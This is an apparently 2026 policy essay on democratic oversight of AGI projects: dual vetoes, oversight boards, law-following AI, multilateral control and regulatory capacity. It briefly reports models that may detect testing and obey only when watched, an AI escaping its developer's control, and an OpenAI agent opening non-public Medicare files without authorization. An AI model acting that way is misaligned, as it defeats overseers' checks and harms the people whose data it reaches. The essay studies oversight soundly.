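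*AGI and World Government* also gives a reason to favour private companies, which is that they are the developers least likely to end up ruling. A company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company's work and can take it over if it becomes too powerful. A government's own project faces no stronger authority at home. Foreign governments might restrain it by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment, but they would be protecting their own interests, not those of the country's voters.

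The note proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It also predicts that even if a company developed advanced AI first, the government would eventually step in and set up its own project in haste and without allies. These conclusions are tentative. Forethought presents the note as work in progress, and the note claims only that the possibility of a world government makes a public project more desirable than it would otherwise be.

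A government's democratic authority depends on its being able to lose elections, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI could let a government avoid ever losing one. Voters might give a government strong democratic authority to begin an AI project, then find a few years later that they could no longer end the project. A company starts with less democratic authority, but it is subject to a government.

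### Bostrom's two vetoes

One way to use that difference is to keep the developer and the government separate, so that each can stop the other. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies continue to develop AGI under the regulation of a host government, and that people and governments around the world be able to buy shares in them. He calls this a kind of "dual veto", in which the company decides what to build and sell and the government can forbid it.

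A private AI company could refuse a president's request to train a model that ranked citizens by political loyalty, and the president would then have to start a public dispute or a lawsuit. The government, in turn, could block the company from releasing a model that helped people make biological weapons. In a government-owned project, the same officials could end up making both decisions. Bostrom also expects a company to be more open than a project controlled by the security services.

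Both vetoes have to work, and the evidence that the company's veto works is mixed. The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows that a developer can refuse a demand, but also that the government can penalize it heavily for refusing. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain the security agencies, because the companies have strongly promoted AI as a national security necessity and often warn against regulation.

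Bostrom expects AI to develop too fast for ordinary regulation, which would weaken the government's veto. He suggests regular meetings with officials, government representatives inside the company, or even a formal partnership. These would help the government act in time, but people who run a project together are less likely to stop each other. The two vetoes would also provide no check if the president and the chief executive wanted the same thing. Congress could then stop them only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

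Bostrom disputes the assumption that public ownership is more representative than private ownership. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8% even if American democracy worked perfectly. He measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the population shares control equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − *p*, or about 0.96 for an American project. Bostrom estimates that it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, so his model would spread influence a little more evenly.

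That comparison is reasonable for someone who cares about global fairness, but American voters would make a different one. Each of them has one vote in an election, while the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, by Bostrom's figures. A citizen with no savings would have no direct vote in the company, although Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them.

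Protecting the company from the president could also weaken Congress. Bostrom wants the US government to promise not to nationalize the company, and he suggests placing some of its data centres abroad. He also considers giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the American data centres would stop unless enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. These measures might prevent a president from seizing the company's systems for a coup, but they would also obstruct a later Congress that voted to take over the company because it had abused its power.

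## Oversight arrangements proposed for a government-run project

Bostrom's two vetoes work only if the developer and the government are separate. If the government runs the project itself, somebody has to build checks into the project or impose them from outside. Hastings-Woodhouse has written a detailed plan for this. She assumes the US government has already put AGI development under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should.

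She announces four priorities for how such a project could avoid catastrophe but sets out only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what would follow success. She calls the danger of concentrated power serious but places it outside her scope.

Four of her seven safety features directly concern accountability: reporting rules, powers to pause, a board, and auditors. The other three are a division that tracks foreign AI programmes and makes plans for crises, a separate project on verifying treaties, and a plan that limits how much AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

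### A board, auditors and a right to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor or a model showed a capability on a predetermined list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one.

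Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to one designated officer. They would then have to justify the halt in writing to the auditors and risk monitors, perhaps within the hour. If the auditors and monitors found the threat credible, the board and a senior executive-branch official would be told within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could abuse this right. She suggests, as an alternative, letting staff request a pause that others must review quickly, which would guard better against sabotage but be slower in an emergency.

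The proposed oversight board would consist of civilian technical experts, and an act of Congress would make its decisions binding. The proposal's main model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites but can only make recommendations. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Before each major step in the AI project, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new data, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the step is safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. The board's independence would depend largely on whether the president could dismiss members at will and replace those who voted against him.

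An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, possibly under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, so that the estimate did not come from the people who wanted to proceed. If the project took the form of a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could also investigate it. That inspector general reports findings to Congress twice a year and to the public within 60 days, leaving out anything that might threaten national security.

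Hastings-Woodhouse offers only a contingency plan against an internal seizure of power. The crisis division would prepare for a group inside the project trying to take control, and the response might involve emergency shutdowns or military intervention. This could work against a rogue director, but it would be of little use if the president, who commands the military, led the group.

The larger gap is in the board's remit. Hastings-Woodhouse confines it as far as possible to technical safety and leaves strategic uses of AI to others, partly to keep a few experts from acquiring too much power. That concern is sensible, but a model that works perfectly could pass all of the board's reviews even if the government used it to spy on the opposition.

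### A nuclear-style chain of command

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) addresses the problem that Hastings-Woodhouse sets aside. Harris and Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. They fear that a political appointee with a four-year term could gain more power than any leader in history simply by happening to oversee the project.

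The proposed model is the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. In some circumstances base commanders have delegated authority to launch without a presidential order, subject to additional checks, because waiting for Washington could take too long. An AI project might likewise let its operators make narrowly defined decisions on the spot and refer the rest to someone more accountable to voters.

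Harris and Harris leave open how many people should have to approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and who should test the chain of command for signs of coercion or foreign influence. They acknowledge that the nuclear comparison is weaker here, since an officer with a missile can choose little more than where to aim and whether to fire, while someone at a keyboard can ask an AI system for almost anything. They therefore want some way to validate instructions before the most dangerous models receive them, and a rule that nobody may consult a highly persuasive model alone.

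The most practical proposal is for overseers to talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers. Government officials complained that some AI companies use policy teams to filter what the government hears, and many researchers said their employers would not let them share their concerns. In a national project, researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. This would make it harder for a director to mislead the overseers, whoever they were.

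Other parts of the plan would weaken Congress. Harris and Harris want "no-year" funding, which remains available until the project spends it, so that a budget dispute can't stop the work. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such money. Legislators could take back unspent funds only by passing a law, which the president could veto. The project would also run offensive operations against Chinese AI efforts from the start. The published text has redactions where it discusses some of these operations, so voters asked to support the project could not find out everything it was for.

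Harris and Harris give officials who care mainly about winning a reason to accept oversight. They expect other countries to choose sides in a race to superintelligence, and they think a public commitment to democratic control would attract partners because China could not credibly make the same commitment.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A board and a chain of command both depend on people noticing an abuse. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a check into the AI system itself. It says developers should design AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the person giving the order. Its four writers include Christoph Winter, who also co-wrote *Radical Optionality*. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, traces the idea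 to the law of agency. An employer cannot release an employee from the duty to obey the law, and without that duty employers could profit by having their staff do the harm.

The case for such agents is strongest inside government, where AI could replace officials who might have refused an order. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* points out that the law protects officials from punishment at work if they refuse an illegal order, and that a later administration might prosecute them if they obey it. Neither the protection nor the threat of prosecution gives an AI system a reason to refuse. In a lecture published by LawAI, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division argues that AI could strengthen presidential control with today's technology and within existing constitutional doctrine.

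*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that agents obey the law before giving them public power. A tester could write pairs of orders that differ in one legally important detail, such as a request to search a suspect's messages with a warrant and the same request without one. A reliable agent would carry out the first and refuse the second. The tester would also have to disguise the illegal order as routine work, split it into harmless-looking steps, and claim that a superior had approved it. An agent that refused too many lawful orders would also fail, since officials would soon switch it off.

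Good test results would not prove that an agent will obey the law in real use. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that some models can tell when they are being tested, so an agent might obey the law only while it believed someone was watching. Agencies also may not wait for reliable tests. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe, and notes that this has not happened.

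Unclear law is a harder problem than open lawbreaking. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* says, as an extreme example, that it would not be clearly illegal to station autonomous drones in every country with orders to attack that country's leader if the system judges this to be in the American interest. Many offences also depend on a person's intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says this concept cannot be straightforwardly applied to AI.

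Within the executive branch, the president ultimately decides whether a doubtful order is lawful. Executive Functions' *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* compares him to the branch's Supreme Court. An AI agent that accepted every opinion from the president's lawyers would restrain him very little, but one that relied on its own reading of the law would give the decision to whoever had trained it, which is hardly more democratic. A workable compromise might be for the agent to refuse orders that plainly violate a statute or a court ruling, and to send doubtful ones to a reviewer who does not answer to the person giving the order.

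Even a law-following agent fails as a safeguard if those in power change the law first. Suppose a president's party passes an act that allows warrantless surveillance of "extremists" and lets the president define the word. The agent would obey the act, at least until a court struck it down. Developers could train the agent to follow the law as it stood on some earlier date, but it would then also disobey laws passed by a new Congress elected on a promise of change. The agent could give the Constitution priority over ordinary statutes and wait for a court to rule before acting on a sweeping new emergency power. That would give other institutions time to act, which may be the most that anyone should expect of it.

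Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a bill, prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, that would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, using lethal autonomous force or tracking people in the United States. Clearer statutes like this would help because an AI agent could apply them far more reliably than it could apply a contract that permits "all lawful uses".

### Sharing control with allies

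Other writers would restrain an American president by including foreign governments in the project. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a US-led partnership with allies. He compares it with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the allied project first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The national project ranks first only on security. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

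Belfield considers giving each member one vote, or a veto, but thinks either could produce deadlock or leave Washington outvoted. He expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify and consult its allies. The allies would still have what he calls "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object and, if ignored, leave. A threat to leave would give them some influence, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. He also argues that a plan this large would provoke public debate in several countries, and that a president could not easily persuade several allies to take part in a secret abuse.

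An ally's threat to leave would lose force as the project advanced, because the computing clusters would be on American soil under American guard, and the ally would have to leave behind any chips it had delivered. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the wartime bomb project, and Washington then denied them access to the weapon. Belfield himself does not treat allies as a sufficient check, and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

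Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the allies formal votes. It is a tentative research note whose author expects many of the details to be wrong. It models the project on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat's members began under interim rules and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. The AGI project's rules would also be temporary, expiring no later than 2045.

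The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the project's rules, and governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

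A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States, with a 52% share, could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the principles that govern its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the agreement of at least five other founders. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits the requirement for founders' agreement, and the voting threshold alone gives weak protection. The United States could get the roughly 15 extra points it needs from later members, without the support of any other founder. If companies bought the full 23% available to them as non-voting shares, and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone.

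Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States breaks the agreement. Half the computing power would be abroad, the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. If the technology allowed it, unlocking the weights would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

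Sharing control among several governments would make it harder for one leader to take sole control of superintelligence, but it could weaken everyday accountability. The eight smaller founders would each hold under 2% of the votes on average, so New Zealand's parliament could dismiss the minister who cast its country's vote without changing any of the project's decisions. Members of Congress would learn about the board's discussions mainly from a representative who worked for the president. Intelligence services also commonly share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on, which can keep information from parliamentary committees. Control would be shared mostly among executives unless a treaty gave each national parliament its own right to obtain documents and question the project's director.

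| Arrangement | Knowledge | Reasons | Consequences | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert board | Good for the board, slow for Congress | Strong on safety, weak on political use | The board can block unsafe steps | Hours for a dangerous training run |
| Nuclear-style chain of command | Good for overseers who can question researchers | Depends on who the overseers are | Several people must approve, but Congress has less hold on the money | Fast, if the project sets it up before it is needed |
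| Law-following AI | None, unless the system reports its refusals | Little, since a refusal explains nothing about the order | Stops clearly illegal acts only | Immediate |
| Allied partnership | Allied governments hear of major plans | They can question Washington | They can leave, at a growing cost | Best before they contribute chips and money |
| Multilateral project | Founding governments know of major decisions | They can demand reasons before a vote | They can block major decisions or shut down data centres | Before deployment, but not before each use |

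### One order under two designs

Suppose the director of a state-led project orders staff to find out which officials have been talking to 300 American journalists. The project's rules allow its best model to be used only for AI research and for defending government networks. Four engineers receive the order, because someone has to connect the model to telephone location records.

Hastings-Woodhouse's design requires a board vote for access to new data. If the director asks for a vote, the board learns of the plan that day and can refuse, though he may argue that the model is technically safe and that its use is a strategic matter outside the board's remit. If he does not ask, an engineer can raise the alarm through the emergency procedure, which could alert the auditors within an hour and the board by evening. But that procedure exists for dangerous training runs, so the engineer would have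 to persuade them that it covers unlawful surveillance. The ordinary dissent channel, in which a small panel reviews the complaint, would probably take weeks. Unless someone went to Congress directly, its members might first learn of the order from an inspector general's report up to six months later, long after the director had his list of names.

In Forethought's multilateral project, the result depends on whether the order counts as a deployment. If it does, the other founding governments hear of it before it starts, and any four of the nine can block it. If it is only a new use of a model the United States already has, American votes are enough to approve it. The other governments might never find out, because the draft treaty doesn't provide for inspectors or shared records of use. A prime minister who did find out could use the shutdown switch within minutes, but few would disable an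 American data centre to protect American journalists. Congress would see no more than it did under the first design, and possibly less.

A law-following model would improve both outcomes by refusing the first instruction. The director would need a legal opinion to override it, which would involve more people and leave a record. Congress could also require the project to notify a committee and an inspector general within a day of any new category of use, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the Joint Committee informed. Legislators could then object on Tuesday, while the engineers were still connecting the data.

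### What nobody could improvise

In an emergency, Congress could create a board within weeks, and a director could in an afternoon give staff the right to stop a training run. Finding board members would take longer. They would need to understand frontier models, hold security clearances and be independent of the project, which might already have recruited most of the leading laboratories' employees. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that few people know both AI and auditing. She also cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, so a distinguished research career would not by itself qualify someone for the board.

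The methods for overseeing the project are even less ready than the people who would use them. Hastings-Woodhouse says that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. A board that applied her rules strictly would have to halt the project, and one under pressure from the president might accept a weak case instead. Tests for hidden loyalties and legal compliance aren't ready either. Auditors need to try them first on existing models, including some with deliberately planted faults, to learn how often the tests miss something. Otherwise, nobody will know how far to trust a clean result from the secret project.

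Reviewers will also need tools to search very large records of what AI systems did. In August 2026 OpenAI promised democratic oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, and said it would help them test tools for examining the inputs, outputs and actions behind AI-assisted decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) leaves the evidence and findings under the reviewers' control. An oversight body that learned its methods from a supplier would still be poorly placed to audit that supplier's model unless it also had experts and tools from elsewhere.

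Oversight built into hardware takes the longest to prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation estimate that chips with built-in limits on their use could take several years to develop and deploy, though under a more optimistic proposal, one design would reach working prototypes after about 18 months of concerted effort. The shutdown switches and divided weights in the multilateral plan would need similar engineering, and the data centres would have to include them from the start.

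## What regulatory capacity consists of and how much governments have

A government would want more than auditors, tests and shutdown switches ready before an AI emergency. Most of the measures Winter and Bullock describe help officials get information. These are reporting and transparency duties, audits, whistleblower protection, information sharing and model evaluations. The others are security standards, definitions that officials can update, and expert hiring. Nearly all of these proposals assume that a private company develops the AI and a government supervises it.

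### What each part lets a regulator do

Transparency duties require a company to publish information about its models, such as its plan for handling catastrophic risks, and reporting duties require it to give an agency more sensitive details, such as internal test results or how it guards its model weights. Without these duties, officials learn only what companies choose to tell them. With reports from every developer, an official could see that one laboratory had dropped a test its competitors still ran, and ask why. Publication also lets outside researchers help analyze the information, but companies can reasonably object to publishing trade secrets, so Winter and Bullock want both duties. They think the burden would be tiny. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have sent the Commerce Department one email every few months.

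An audit lets a regulator check a company's account of itself, provided the auditor looks at the right things. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework under which each laboratory would write its own safety plan, report on it and decide what to leave out of the published version. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the yearly auditor would check only whether the laboratory had followed its plan. A laboratory could therefore pass even if its plan ignored a serious danger. Winter and Bullock would have auditors also judge whether the plan is adequate. The Institute would have companies file an unredacted report with a regulator, and have someone else settle disputes over what they may withhold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues in general for relying on verifiable evidence over faith in institutions.

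Employees may know about dangers that no reporting form covers. California law protects people who report legal violations, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking the law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released a similar model to everyone without warning. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks, so an engineer on another team might have no protection. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill this gap for "substantial and specific" dangers, whether or not anyone had broken a law.

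Information sharing gets a warning to the people who can act on it. If evaluators find that a model can help attack power stations, they need a secure way to tell the energy department and the companies that run the stations. Winter and Bullock think a government could not set up such channels on short notice. The Institute for Security and Technology suspects that sorting out clearances and classification rules may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Companies also need to know that they can warn each other about a danger without breaking competition law.

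Model evaluations let a government test a company's claims for itself. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a test that CAISI developed with the company Scale AI. The test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely, and a government without private tests could mistake the resulting higher scores for evidence of safety.

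The test is also rare evidence of how long capacity takes to build. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025 and released this first test more than a year and a half later, in the autumn of 2026. They may have spent some of that time on other work, and a better-funded office might have been faster. But a regulator would need dozens of tests, and this one covered a single field.

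Security standards protect a regulator's ability to act on what it learns. If a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer can delay its release, but this achieves little if a foreign intelligence service has already copied the weights. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards and then make them a condition of federal contracts and grants, as the Pentagon does with its cybersecurity certification.

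A regulator that can update its definitions can bring a new kind of system under existing rules without a new statute. It could also write rules that take effect only after a specified event, such as a model passing a threshold on a hacking test. The EU AI Act is flexible in many ways but attaches its duties to "models", and Winter and Bullock note that nobody is sure when a modified model becomes a new one. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that flexibility also has a danger, because a body that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which will usually be an AI company.

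Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important part of regulatory capacity, since reports are little use to an agency where nobody understands them. Private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the government could call in during an emergency. This would be much cheaper than hiring them, but the experts would be judging companies they had recently worked for and would return to.

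### Why the list leaves out emergency powers

Winter and Bullock chose not to recommend expanding emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They acknowledge that somebody would have to act quickly if an AI system escaped its developer's control or terrorists used one to design a pathogen, and for years emergency authority was a central concern of writers on AI policy. But a president could use the same authority to punish opponents or stay in power. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A government might legitimately need to cut an AI company out of military supply chains or make it change a dangerous model, but the administration did the first and threatened the second over the terms of a contract.

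They therefore favour measures that increase a government's ability to protect people without equally increasing its ability to threaten them. An office that is good at testing models meets this standard fairly well, but a power to seize computing clusters does not. Security measures are a less clear case, because a clearance system that keeps spies out of a laboratory also lets officials decide which researchers may work there.

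Winter and Bullock leave out new emergency powers but do not propose to narrow the existing ones. The omission also means that a regulator with excellent information but no authority might see a disaster coming and have to ask Congress for a law. Winter and Bullock point out that this can be slow, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

### CAISI, the UK institute and the European AI Office

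CAISI, the main federal office for testing frontier AI, is small and has no basis in statute. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A federal loan raises this to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models do what people intend. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and neither the companies nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings.

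The temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how little influence CAISI had. Its staff appear to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The test results seem to have had little effect on the outcome, and more testing staff would not have changed that.

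CAISI has also become less stable and less open. The White House removed a new director in April 2026, four days after he started, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the office from publishing its model assessments. By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

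The UK AI Security Institute has a much larger budget than CAISI. ABC News puts it at about eight times CAISI's, Transformer at almost six times, and Bullock (2026) at ten times. The first two ratios differ largely because Transformer includes the loan in CAISI's funding. Both imply that the institute has between 80 and 90 million dollars a year.

The institute cannot compel companies to do anything either, but companies seem to take its work seriously. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. This only partly supports the view that the British tests are better, since CAISI may have reported flaws privately. The institute also has closer ties to its government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency,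 became its interim director.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has far stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry. Winter and Bullock report that it struggles to recruit experts, partly because of slow hiring and political pressure to balance nationalities. Most frontier developers are American, so Europe's influence over them depends mainly on their wish to sell there.

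| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than three times CAISI's | More than 125 in 2025, with many other duties |
| Legal basis | Executive decision | Executive decision | Commission decision and the EU AI Act |
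| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission demands it |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

No government in the table has the money, the experts and the legal authority together. Britain has built expertise but cannot require companies to give it access, while the EU has the authority but may not have enough people to use it. The United States, where most of the companies are, has little expertise or authority.

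### Laws and promises in December 2026

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and issue a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require an independent audit.

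New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. In its June proposal, OpenAI groups both laws with Illinois' SB 315 and treats the three as sharing the same core requirements. It wants Congress to adopt those requirements nationally and then stop the states from regulating the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about the order of these steps, because Congress could displace the state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop the tests meant to replace them, and neither system would work in the meantime.

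The EU requires more detailed information than American laws do. Companies that sign its code of practice must write a safety framework and a separate report on how each model complies with that framework. Winter and Bullock consider the narrower American laws appropriate, because state governments generally cannot store or analyse sensitive technical reports securely. The federal government could do so, but no federal law requires companies to send it these reports.

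The federal measures of 2026 were voluntary. An executive order in early June invited companies to submit models for testing before release. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not see which tests the government considered sufficient.

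On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the arrangement "tremendous self-policing". If every company appoints a rigorous auditor, the Accord could produce more scrutiny than SB 53 does. But it is not legally enforceable, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

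The bill in Congress most likely to add some capacity is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it in late June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The vote was unanimous, so money for CAISI is not a partisan issue. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs about $100 million. He offered an amendment to provide that much but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need.

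A broader draft from Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would require frontier companies to hire licensed auditors but not to follow their recommendations. It lost most of its chance of passing in 2026 because it would also have overridden state laws more widely than most Democrats would accept. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Ordinary funding was also late. On 12 November the Senate's 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft.

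### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, between one and three months later. It told the government between 10 and 40 days after that, on 10 September.

A reporting deadline can shorten only the delay after the company learns of an incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by between one and about five weeks. California's 15-day deadline would have brought it forward by at most 25 days, and not at all if OpenAI learned of the incident on or after 26 August.

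Neither American law would clearly have applied. New York's was not yet in force. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a realized catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, but opening files on a health portal would probably not qualify. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to EU authorities. Australia's data-breach law puts the duty to report mainly on whoever holds the data, and they can report an intrusion only if they notice it.

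The most useful deadline would have been a duty to report any unauthorized access by an AI agent, harmful or not, to the owner of the affected system and its government within 72 hours of discovery. Australia would then have known by 3 September at the latest. But this rule would not have shortened the longer delay, which came before OpenAI discovered the intrusion. That would have required a duty for OpenAI to record what its agents did and review the records promptly, with auditors checking that it did so. If staff had found the intrusion within a week and taken another month to report it, Australia would still have heard sooner than it did.

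Such a duty may be coming in the United States. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter includes the question of whether laboratories should have to notify the government of breaches and hacking incidents. Those notifications would help Australia only if the US government passed them on, so arrangements for sharing information between governments matter. Defining what must be reported could also take years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

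### Who supervises the state

If the agent had belonged to a secret US government project, hardly any of these rules would have mattered. California cannot fine a federal agency, and the officials running the project would have decided whether to tell Australia. A company doing the work under a federal contract would still have to obey SB 53, but the law lets companies omit from their published documents anything that would endanger national security.

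Europe has a similar gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The European AI Office could order an American company to withdraw a chatbot, but it would have no authority over a French or German project that built AI only for the armed forces.

The offices that test models are also part of the executive. Some people welcome CAISI's closer ties to the White House because they could bring it more money and attention. More of both could well make it better at supervising companies. But the same ties would make CAISI a poor judge of a project run by the White House, which could choose the office's director and keep its findings secret, as the administration already did with its reports on private models. The British institute's links to the prime minister and the intelligence services would create the same problem if Britain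 ran its own project.

Whistleblower protection also works differently when the state is the developer. The Senate bill would protect people who take their concerns to a government agency. That is sensible for employees of a private company, but an employee of a secret state project might be reporting the danger to the people responsible for it. American intelligence staff can already bring urgent concerns to the congressional intelligence committees, but the usual route goes through an inspector general and then the head of the agency.

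Congress has few technical experts of its own. It stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, now does some of that office's work, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. H.R. 9363 would double CAISI's regular budget without giving Congress any model evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that policymakers need their own ability to develop policy, since merely approving what companies propose would not be democratic. A legislature that relied on the executive's experts to judge a state-led project would be in much the same position.

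In November 2026 the executive made it harder for Congress to get information from outside the government as well. On 16 November the White House counsel told agencies to get his office's approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Four days later, Trump ordered federal contractors to consult the White House before answering questions from Congress, and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged. Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that companies that disobey could lose their contracts and be suspended from future federal work. The order does not mention AI. Trump issued it in response to investigations that Democrats plan to begin in January, many into contracts with companies linked to his family.

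It nonetheless applies to any AI company with a federal contract. If a Senate committee asked such a company whether it was training a classified model, the company would have to consult the White House first, even if the White House was directing the work. Employees and investors would still know about the training, and Congress could issue a subpoena and go to court, since executive privilege is far from absolute. But such court cases are often slow, and a company that depended on government contracts would have a strong reason to wait for the result.

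## Whether earlier capacity makes a government takeover less likely

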